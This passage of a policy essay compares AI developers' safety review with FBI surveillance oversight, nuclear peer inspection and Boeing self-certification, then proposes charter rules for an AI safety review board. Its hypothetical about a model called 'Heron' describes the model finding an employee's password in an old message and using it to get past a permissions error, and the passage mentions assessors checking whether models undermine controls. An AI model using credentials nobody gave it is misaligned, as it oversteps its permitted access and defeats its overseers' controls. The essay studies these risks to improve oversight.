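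There is little sign so far that customers and investors punish careless developers, though in principle they could do so faster than voters can punish a careless agency. Demand for OpenAI's $200 plan exceeded the company's computing power even after the attack on Hugging Face. The subscribers who sued four developers in September 2026 complained about a possible slowdown, and in 2023 OpenAI's investors pressed for Altman's return.

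Securities law may do more, because investors can sue a company that misleads them about important risks. Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, and it disclosed in that filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threat of lawsuits may partly explain the disclosure, since it gives the lawyers who check a share offering a strong reason to insist on candour.

Secrecy laws also restrict developers less than the agencies, since developers can usually publish safety test results without asking the government. But they can keep those results private indefinitely, whereas officials must review significant FISA court opinions for release. So the public may eventually learn more about the FBI's internal decisions than about OpenAI's.

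The most unusual difference is that AI developers' leaders ask for regulation. In September 2026, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory testing, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations that a model must pass before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). The FBI, by contrast, resisted both labelling its searches for Americans and recording why it ran those searches.

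Supporting regulation in general commits a company to little, and a national law could replace stricter state laws, depending on how Congress wrote it. Positions on specific bills are better evidence of whether a company wants to be regulated, and Anthropic disagrees with Google and OpenAI on the Massachusetts proposal. The leaders' statements are probably sincere in part, but Anthropic was presumably also sincere when it promised to pause.

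### Mistakes that nobody can undo

The FBI and the Justice Department's National Security Division learned from thousands of improper searches over about eight years. Most of those searches affected few people, and the government could usually delete information it should not have had. A single mistaken search rarely does lasting harm, though surveillance can, as it did in the FBI's campaign against Martin Luther King Jr.

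Many AI mistakes can be corrected too. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. But it cannot recall a model after it has published the weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) or after a thief has copied them. It also cannot undo an attack that someone has carried out with the model's help.

A clean record says little about such dangers. If every release has the same independent chance *p* of causing a disaster, the chance of *n* releases without one is:

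(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If each release carried a 10 percent risk, a developer would have about a 4 percent chance of getting through 30 releases safely. Thirty safe releases are therefore fairly good evidence that the risk is below 10 percent, but showing that it is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000. Even that figure is optimistic, because each new model can do more than the earlier ones.

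Industries with rare disasters try to learn from smaller events. The US nuclear industry, for example, took corrective measures when emergency reactor shutdowns became more frequent in late 2023 and early 2024, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. OpenAI's published cases of misbehaving agents could serve the same purpose, provided that small incidents have the same causes as large ones and someone acts in time.

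Sometimes a product stays in use even after a disaster. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The model stayed in service, and less than five months later another crashed in Ethiopia in strikingly similar circumstances, killing 157, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

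### Declassified failures and later improvement

The declassified record covers failures more thoroughly than successes, so someone who read only the court's opinions could easily conclude that internal checks almost always fail.

But some of the best evidence on the spy agencies comes from random samples rather than cases chosen for their failures. The FBI's sample of files on national security letters revealed serious problems, while the Justice Department's National Security Division found good compliance in its sample of searches from 2024. AI developers write most of their own public record, so it is probably biased toward successes rather than failures, and a direct comparison would make them look better than they are.

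The FBI's improvement is a better objection. Its error rate fell sharply within about three years, so anyone who predicted permanent failure in 2021 would have been wrong. The analogy therefore supports predicting early failures followed by improvement, if outsiders examine individual decisions and can insist on changes. METR has begun to examine individual decisions at Anthropic but has no power to insist on changes. The FBI also took about five years to begin its main reforms after NSD noticed the problem, and AI developers may release many generations of models in that time.

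### Peer inspection at nuclear plants

Private companies that manage dangerous technology may be a better guide to AI developers than government agencies are. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that industry bodies have been key to improving safety in aviation and nuclear power, and that AI developers can learn from them. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, are more doubtful. They studied seven sets of security rules in US industries and rated the likelihood of compliance as high under government enforcement, medium-low under an industry certification scheme and low under self-regulation. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and they concern security against theft and misuse more than safety in general.

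| | US nuclear plants | Boeing aircraft | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the internal or industry check? | Inspectors from an industry body and other plants | Boeing employees acting for the regulator | Mostly the developer's own staff |
| Who can stop the work? | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission | The Federal Aviation Administration | Mostly the developer, though the EU can remove a model from its market |
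| What makes refusal costly? | Lost electricity sales | Competition with Airbus | Competition with other developers |

US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. Every company licensed to run a US nuclear plant belongs to it. Teams that include staff from other plants inspect each plant about every two years and judge it against standards that are often stricter than the law. The results affect the owner's insurance rates. If a member will not fix a serious problem, INPO can go to the member's chief executive, then to its board, and finally suspend its membership. If INPO learns that a plant has broken federal rules, it makes sure the regulator hears about it.

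Much of the pressure comes from other executives. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) describes private meetings at which the heads of badly performing plants must explain themselves to their peers. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, calling INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

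The results look good. US reactors ran about 60 percent of the time a year after Three Mile Island and more than 90 percent by 2010. Running time measures reliability more than safety, though, and federal regulation also became stricter after the accident. INPO wrote the account of its work that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published, and it keeps its plant evaluations confidential. The system has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel over several years.

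In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees calls the success of the nuclear power industry's self-regulation surprising. The book's title suggests an explanation: an accident at one plant could ruin every operator, so each had a reason to worry about the others. AI developers are partly in the same position, since a catastrophe caused by one could bring severe restrictions on all of them. But INPO's members share operating data and agree not to use it for competitive advantage, while AI developers treat similar information as a trade secret. Cooperation can also bring antitrust claims, as the September 2026 lawsuit shows.

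Peer inspection also takes far more people than outside evaluators of AI currently have. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) serves 22 members with about 375 staff, a budget of about $110 million and about 650 experts borrowed briefly from the nuclear industry each year. METR's team at Anthropic amounted to about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks.

Young companies may not want inspectors. Camacho reports that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. One of the others, Oklo, which Altman backs, hopes to join. Several said they needed more time or made no commitment. These companies have not yet seen the savings that persuaded established operators, and AI developers would start from the same position.

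A regulator may also do less because an industry seems to be policing itself. Nieh has cited the nuclear industry's strong safety culture to justify plans that include fewer federal inspections. INPO, the industry's peer inspection body, earned its reputation alongside a regulator with the power to close plants, so its record is poor evidence of what peer inspection would achieve without such a regulator.

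### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration lets some Boeing employees check on its behalf that aircraft meet its rules. Their position resembles that of safety staff at an AI developer, because Boeing pays them and competes by selling the products they approve. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 39 percent of respondents to a 2016 Boeing survey said they perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it.

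Both 737 MAX crashes involved software that could push the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty reading from one sensor. In 2013, Boeing staff planned to describe this software as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might mean higher costs and "a greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed to the plan. The committee found no evidence that the employee told the agency about it.

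The FAA's representatives also knew of more direct warnings. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated in a simulator, and judged the result "catastrophic". Four representatives knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that any of them informed the FAA. In 2016, another representative raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and the software activating repeatedly. Boeing did not properly address the concerns, and the representative did not pass them on to the FAA.

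Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, but the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General reached similar conclusions about the arrangement. It found that Boeing's certification unit was not independent enough, and that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the software until after the first crash.

These failures closely match those in the intelligence record. Boeing staff chose a description that reduced scrutiny, and reviewers left out facts that the outside authority needed. This supports the assumption that such failures come from the checks and pressures rather than being peculiar to spying. It also suggests that commercial competition makes them worse, since the committee traced many of Boeing's decisions to its efforts to compete with Airbus.

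The inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but two of the certified aircraft still crashed. An AI developer could likewise follow its safety framework exactly and release a dangerous model. The FBI's compliance figures could not reveal this kind of problem because they only measure whether the rules were followed.

The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft in 2019, and for 787s in 2022, but pressure on the company's certification staff continued. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2024) found that the FAA was still struggling to handle allegations of such pressure, and the Senate Commerce Committee cited further reports from an expert panel and whistleblowers in a letter. ArcaMax reported that the FAA fined Boeing $3.1 million in September 2025,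 partly because an employee had pressed a member of the certification unit to sign off on a 737 MAX.

That same month the FAA began an unusually direct test of self-certification. Boeing and the FAA issued the final certificates in alternate weeks so the agency could compare the results. The FAA (2026) reported comparable findings over eight months and returned the task to Boeing in July 2026. This is encouraging evidence that employees can apply a clear standard as well as a regulator can. But Boeing knew the FAA was comparing the results, and the test covered finished aircraft built to an approved design. The fatal mistakes were in the design itself, where reviewers had to judge something new, as they do with each major AI model.

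## Designing a safety review board in the light of the record

A developer cannot place itself under the oversight of a court or Congress, but it can write a strong charter for its own safety review board. The intelligence record supports six provisions for that charter. A determined chief executive could get around most of them, but they would make it harder to skip a review by accident and easier for others to notice when someone skips one on purpose.

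### Blocking unapproved use

In the first year that every U.S. person query needed an attorney's approval, NSD found 49 that FBI staff had run without it. A developer can prevent this kind of lapse by building the rule into its software. The system that runs its models would not start a model without a recorded approval for that version, with those settings, for that group of users.

OpenAI already has a central control, called Control Room, that could be adapted for this. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), it can cut off a model's output even if the researcher's own program has no stop function. In frontier research, the output also stops if Control Room fails. OpenAI built it to halt work in progress, but a similar system could check for approval before work starts.

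The drawback is that legitimate work stops whenever the approval system breaks or the reviewers are slow. People who wait too long may also bypass the system. Mitch and colleagues, at the research organization RAND, found that when a federal programme fell behind in authorizing cloud services, some agencies used services it had not certified. A board would therefore need review deadlines and an emergency procedure, which could be modelled on the exception for immediate danger to life in Judge Walton's 2009 order. An emergency approval at a developer could expire after 24 hours, and the team would have to report its use to the board by the next business day.

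### Recording refusals

The FBI could not supply an example of its Deputy Director refusing a search, because it filed only the approvals. A safety review board should log every request, including any that it refuses or that teams withdraw. The log should also show any conditions the reviewers added, since a board that approves every request may still make models safer by attaching safeguards. A spreadsheet would be enough, because a developer makes few major decisions.

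A log would still miss some refusals, because teams may sound out a reviewer informally and file only the requests they expect the board to approve. Company lawyers may also object that the log would give anyone who sues the company a list of the dangers it had discussed. That risk is real, and is one reason to want a board's work kept under legal privilege.

### Deciding what needs review

NSD's lawyers discovered the FBI's participants filter partly because they sometimes watched agents at work. A developer needs a coverage officer in a similar position, someone from outside the project who can decide that a model, update or internal tool needs review. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, suggest that some board members could attend research project meetings. The coverage officer would also need a list of every job running on the company's computers,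 because a team may not hold a meeting about a model it considers unimportant.

Few people have the expertise to be coverage officers, and each one hired is one fewer person building safeguards. An officer who spends months observing a team may also come to share its opinion of what matters. The company could rotate its officers, although newcomers would understand less of what they saw. Even so, an officer who has grown too friendly with a team is probably a better judge of what needs review than the team itself.

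### Looking for omitted evidence

The Woods File for the Carter Page surveillance application covered only the claims in the application, so checking it could not reveal that the FBI had left out Page's work with the CIA. To find omissions, a reviewer should therefore go through the raw test results, monitoring alerts and staff complaints before reading the safety case, and list the facts that might lead the board to refuse approval. Comparing this list with the safety case would then show what the project team had left out.

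Schuett and colleagues warn that managers may give a board biased information, intentionally or not, and may bury important facts in long documents. They recommend that the board draw on several sources of information, including a few trusted employees.

Checking for omissions is slow, as NSD found with its completeness reviews, and a developer's tests can produce far more text than a wiretap case. AI models could do much of the reading, but a developer should not rely on the model under review to find the evidence against it. Project staff will complain, correctly, that a reviewer can find something missing from any document. The board could limit the search with a standard like the FBI's 2021 rule, which covers information that might reasonably cast doubt on an application.

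### Protecting reviewers from the chief executive

The FBI told its internal auditors that it would move them to another division while the inspector general was still evaluating their office. To prevent this at an AI developer, the head of the safety review board could report to the company's independent directors, who alone could dismiss that person or cut the budget. Schuett and colleagues would let a board member be removed only by a special majority and for a special reason, never for a decision the member had made. They also favour indirect funding. Meta, for example, pays several years in advance into a trust that supports its Oversight Board, which rules on what people may post on Facebook and Instagram.

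If the reviewers were independent, the chief executive would lose control of a team that can delay the company's most valuable products. Independence can also make reviewers less informed, because colleagues may share less with people they see as opponents.

Formal protection can fail too, as it did when President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general. In 2022 the police equipment company Axon announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board. Nine of the eleven members resigned publicly. They could not make Axon consult them, but by resigning they let the public know that it had not. A protected reporting line may similarly make it hard for executives to ignore or remove reviewers without anyone noticing.

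### Giving notice of rule changes

Anthropic narrowed its security standard about a week before first applying it to a model. A developer could promise to send any change in its rules or thresholds to an outside body, such as a regulator or METR, 30 days before it took effect. The notice would include the reason for it and a list of the models close to the threshold. Changes that made the rules stricter could apply immediately.

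The waiting period would delay fixes to needlessly strict rules. The outside body could not reject a change, so critics might call the notice a formality, but the company would have to explain the timing of a change before benefiting from it.

A company can also reinterpret the text without changing it, as the NSA did with the word "archived". The duty to give notice should therefore cover any written interpretation that exempts a model from review.

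A developer could start logging refusals and giving notice of rule changes within weeks, and has little excuse not to. The coverage officer and the search for omitted evidence would cost much more, but they would probably find the most serious problems. Checks that looked only at what staff had submitted missed both the participants filter and the omissions about Page.

### One request under two charters

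Suppose an AI developer has trained a model called Heron, which is much better at programming than the model its staff now use. A large training run keeps crashing, costing $1 million a day, and the infrastructure team wants Heron to find the fault. Staff have finished nine of the fourteen planned evaluations. One of the five still under way tests whether Heron gets around security restrictions. The team leader emails the head of the safety review board to say that counsel has agreed to let the team use Heron.

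The team leader asked a company lawyer whether state law required the company to publish a report before employees used the model, and the lawyer said it did not. Nobody asked whether the company's own rules allowed staff to use Heron before its evaluations were complete.

The weak charter requires a review of "significant internal deployments" and lets the project team decide which deployments are significant. The team leader calls the work debugging, which sounds like part of testing. The head of the board sees that counsel has agreed and replies "fine". That evening Heron gets access to the company's code and internal messages. It runs into a permissions error, finds an employee's password in an old message and uses it to finish the repair. Training resumes in the morning. Two weeks later, the last evaluation shows that Heron often uses passwords it comes across, but nobody connects this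 with the repair, and the company reports that it missed no required reviews that year.

Under the strong charter, Heron does not start because the system finds no approval for its use outside the sandbox. The team files a request, which goes into the log. The coverage officer decides that this is an internal deployment, whatever the team calls it, and phones the lawyer, who explains what the team leader had asked. Another reviewer searches Heron's training records and finds three occasions when it tried passwords that nobody had given it. The team had left these out because it attributed them to a faulty test.

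The board refuses the request but approves a narrower one. Heron may work for 72 hours on a copy of the code in a sandbox, without passwords or internet access, and engineers must make any repair themselves. The chief executive can overrule the board only in writing, with a copy to the independent directors the same day, but chooses not to overrule it. The repair takes four days instead of one, which costs the company an extra $3 million.

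This story favours the strong charter because Heron misbehaves. Most such shortcuts would probably do no harm, and a company that lost $3 million each time might fall behind a less careful competitor. But the danger is realistic. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI considers moving a model from research to staff use a major change in risk, because the model can then reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages.

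A charter also has to specify when evaluations must be finished. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework states that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", including after deployment. From that wording alone, the infrastructure team would not know whether Heron's last five evaluations had to be finished before deployment.

Completing all fourteen would not have proved Heron safe, either. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on long tasks. A limited number of staff used it and saw new kinds of failure that OpenAI's evaluations had missed. The company paused access, then used the failures to design new evaluations. This is a good argument for approving limited use under close monitoring instead of refusing, because real work can reveal problems that tests do not.

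### Ethics boards, outside assessors and regulators

Schuett and colleagues distinguish ethics boards inside a company from external boards that work for it under contract. An external board can have the power to make binding decisions, but a company that ignored a decision would be liable only for breach of contract. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept a board with that power. An internal board gets information more easily, but management can disband it. With either kind, other teams may assess risks less thoroughly because they expect the board to do it, just as FBI supervisors may have relied on later reviewers to catch mistakes.

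OpenAI is trying a different arrangement. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its work from inside the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes plans for a team of six to spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them, including when OpenAI's own staff are using the models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

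These assessors can watch the work directly, as NSD's lawyers did. But Apollo Research has agreed to limits on its access, and an assessor who stays for six weeks may see only one or two release decisions. Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it does not meet the pledge, but welcomes the choice of assessors and points out that OpenAI let them in voluntarily.

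Outside assessors also need the freedom to publish. Apollo Research negotiated the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, but decided which non-public information METR could disclose. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments. METR still depends on developers for access, however.

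Mitch and colleagues outline three schemes for AI security with stronger enforcement. The strictest would have Congress create an institute that inspects developers, tries to break into their systems and can suspend their operations. Another would require federal agencies to buy only from authorized developers. The mildest would have an industry body certify developers and publish a list of those that pass.

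Evidence from other industries supports independent checking. The US health department at first relied mainly on healthcare organizations to assess their own data protection. When it began auditing a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. The FBI's inspectors similarly found hundreds of unreported violations in the bureau's national security letters.

Regulators can fall behind as well. The health department lost 30 percent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023 while complaints rose. The Department of Homeland Security went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants, and rules for AI would go out of date much sooner.

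| Proposal | Power over the developer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| External ethics board | Binding decisions, if the contract provides for them | Few companies are likely to agree |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Assessment and public reports | Short visits with limited access |
| Government-enforced standards | Inspections, penalties and suspension | Needs an act of Congress and imposes the highest costs |
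| Review body under legal privilege | Mostly advice | Outsiders cannot read its findings |

### What legal privilege protects and hides

The last design in the table, from a proposal on an online AI safety forum, is for companies that sell AI to governments. A body of seven senior employees would review contracts involving weapons or the profiling of individuals. A company lawyer would attend every deliberation so that the discussions and findings fell under attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients. Only the company's general counsel could waive the privilege.

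The body could not block a contract. If executives overruled it and it maintained its objection, the company would add the case to a total it reported each year to employees who work on AI. The company would also have to give those employees 30 days' notice before dissolving the body, and tell them about any unresolved findings. The body's powers are modest partly so that executives would have less reason to resist it.

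Privilege would let reviewers write frankly without worrying that a plaintiff might later quote their doubts in court. It could also persuade a cautious company to create a review board. The company could still choose to release some of the board's work to show a court that it had taken care.

American courts do not treat a meeting as privileged merely because a lawyer attends. Attorney-client privilege covers communications, not the underlying facts, and a company that relies on privileged advice in its defence may have to disclose related advice as well.

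Legal privilege would hide the reasoning that outsiders most need to check, as secrecy hid John Yoo's. A yearly count of overruled objections would not show whether the reviewers had interpreted the company's standards leniently, and a count of zero could mean that they never objected.

A better arrangement would separate legal advice from the record of decisions. The lawyers' memos would stay privileged. The request, the test results, the board's decision and any conditions would be ordinary business records, which independent directors and outside assessors could read. Plaintiffs might obtain those records too, so some reviewers would write less. That drawback seems acceptable, because a board whose decisions nobody else can examine could repeat the same mistake for years.

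### Six predictions

The following predictions are inferences from the intelligence record, and none of the researchers named above has made them. Each comes with an observation that would count against it.

1. When independent auditors first read a large developer's individual decisions, they will find at least twice as many departures from its safety framework as the company had reported for the same period. The audits that Illinois requires from 2028 may test this. An audit that covered every major decision and found nothing new would be strong evidence against it.

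2. Most of the serious review failures that become public by the end of 2028 will involve something the reviewers never saw, such as an internal tool, a later version of a model or a changed setting. The prediction will be wrong if, in most cases, the reviewers had seen the dangerous feature and approved it.

3. In the three months before a model is likely to reach a threshold, developers will loosen that threshold more often than they tighten it. This is the least certain of the six, because there have been few such changes so far. A run of changes that made the rules stricter would count against it.

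4. When developers correct factual errors in their safety reports, most corrections will make their models look more dangerous, or their safeguards weaker, than the original report did. If the errors are random, about half of the corrections should go the other way.

5. No leading developer will give outside evaluators the power to block a training run or a release before the end of 2028 unless a law requires it. A single signed contract granting that power would refute this.

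6. If outsiders examine a developer's individual decisions every year and can insist on changes, repeated violations of the same rule will fall by at least half within three years. The FBI improved faster than that once its main reforms began. If a developer under such review were still breaking the same rule just as often after three years, the FBI's improvement would be a poor guide to what AI companies can achieve.
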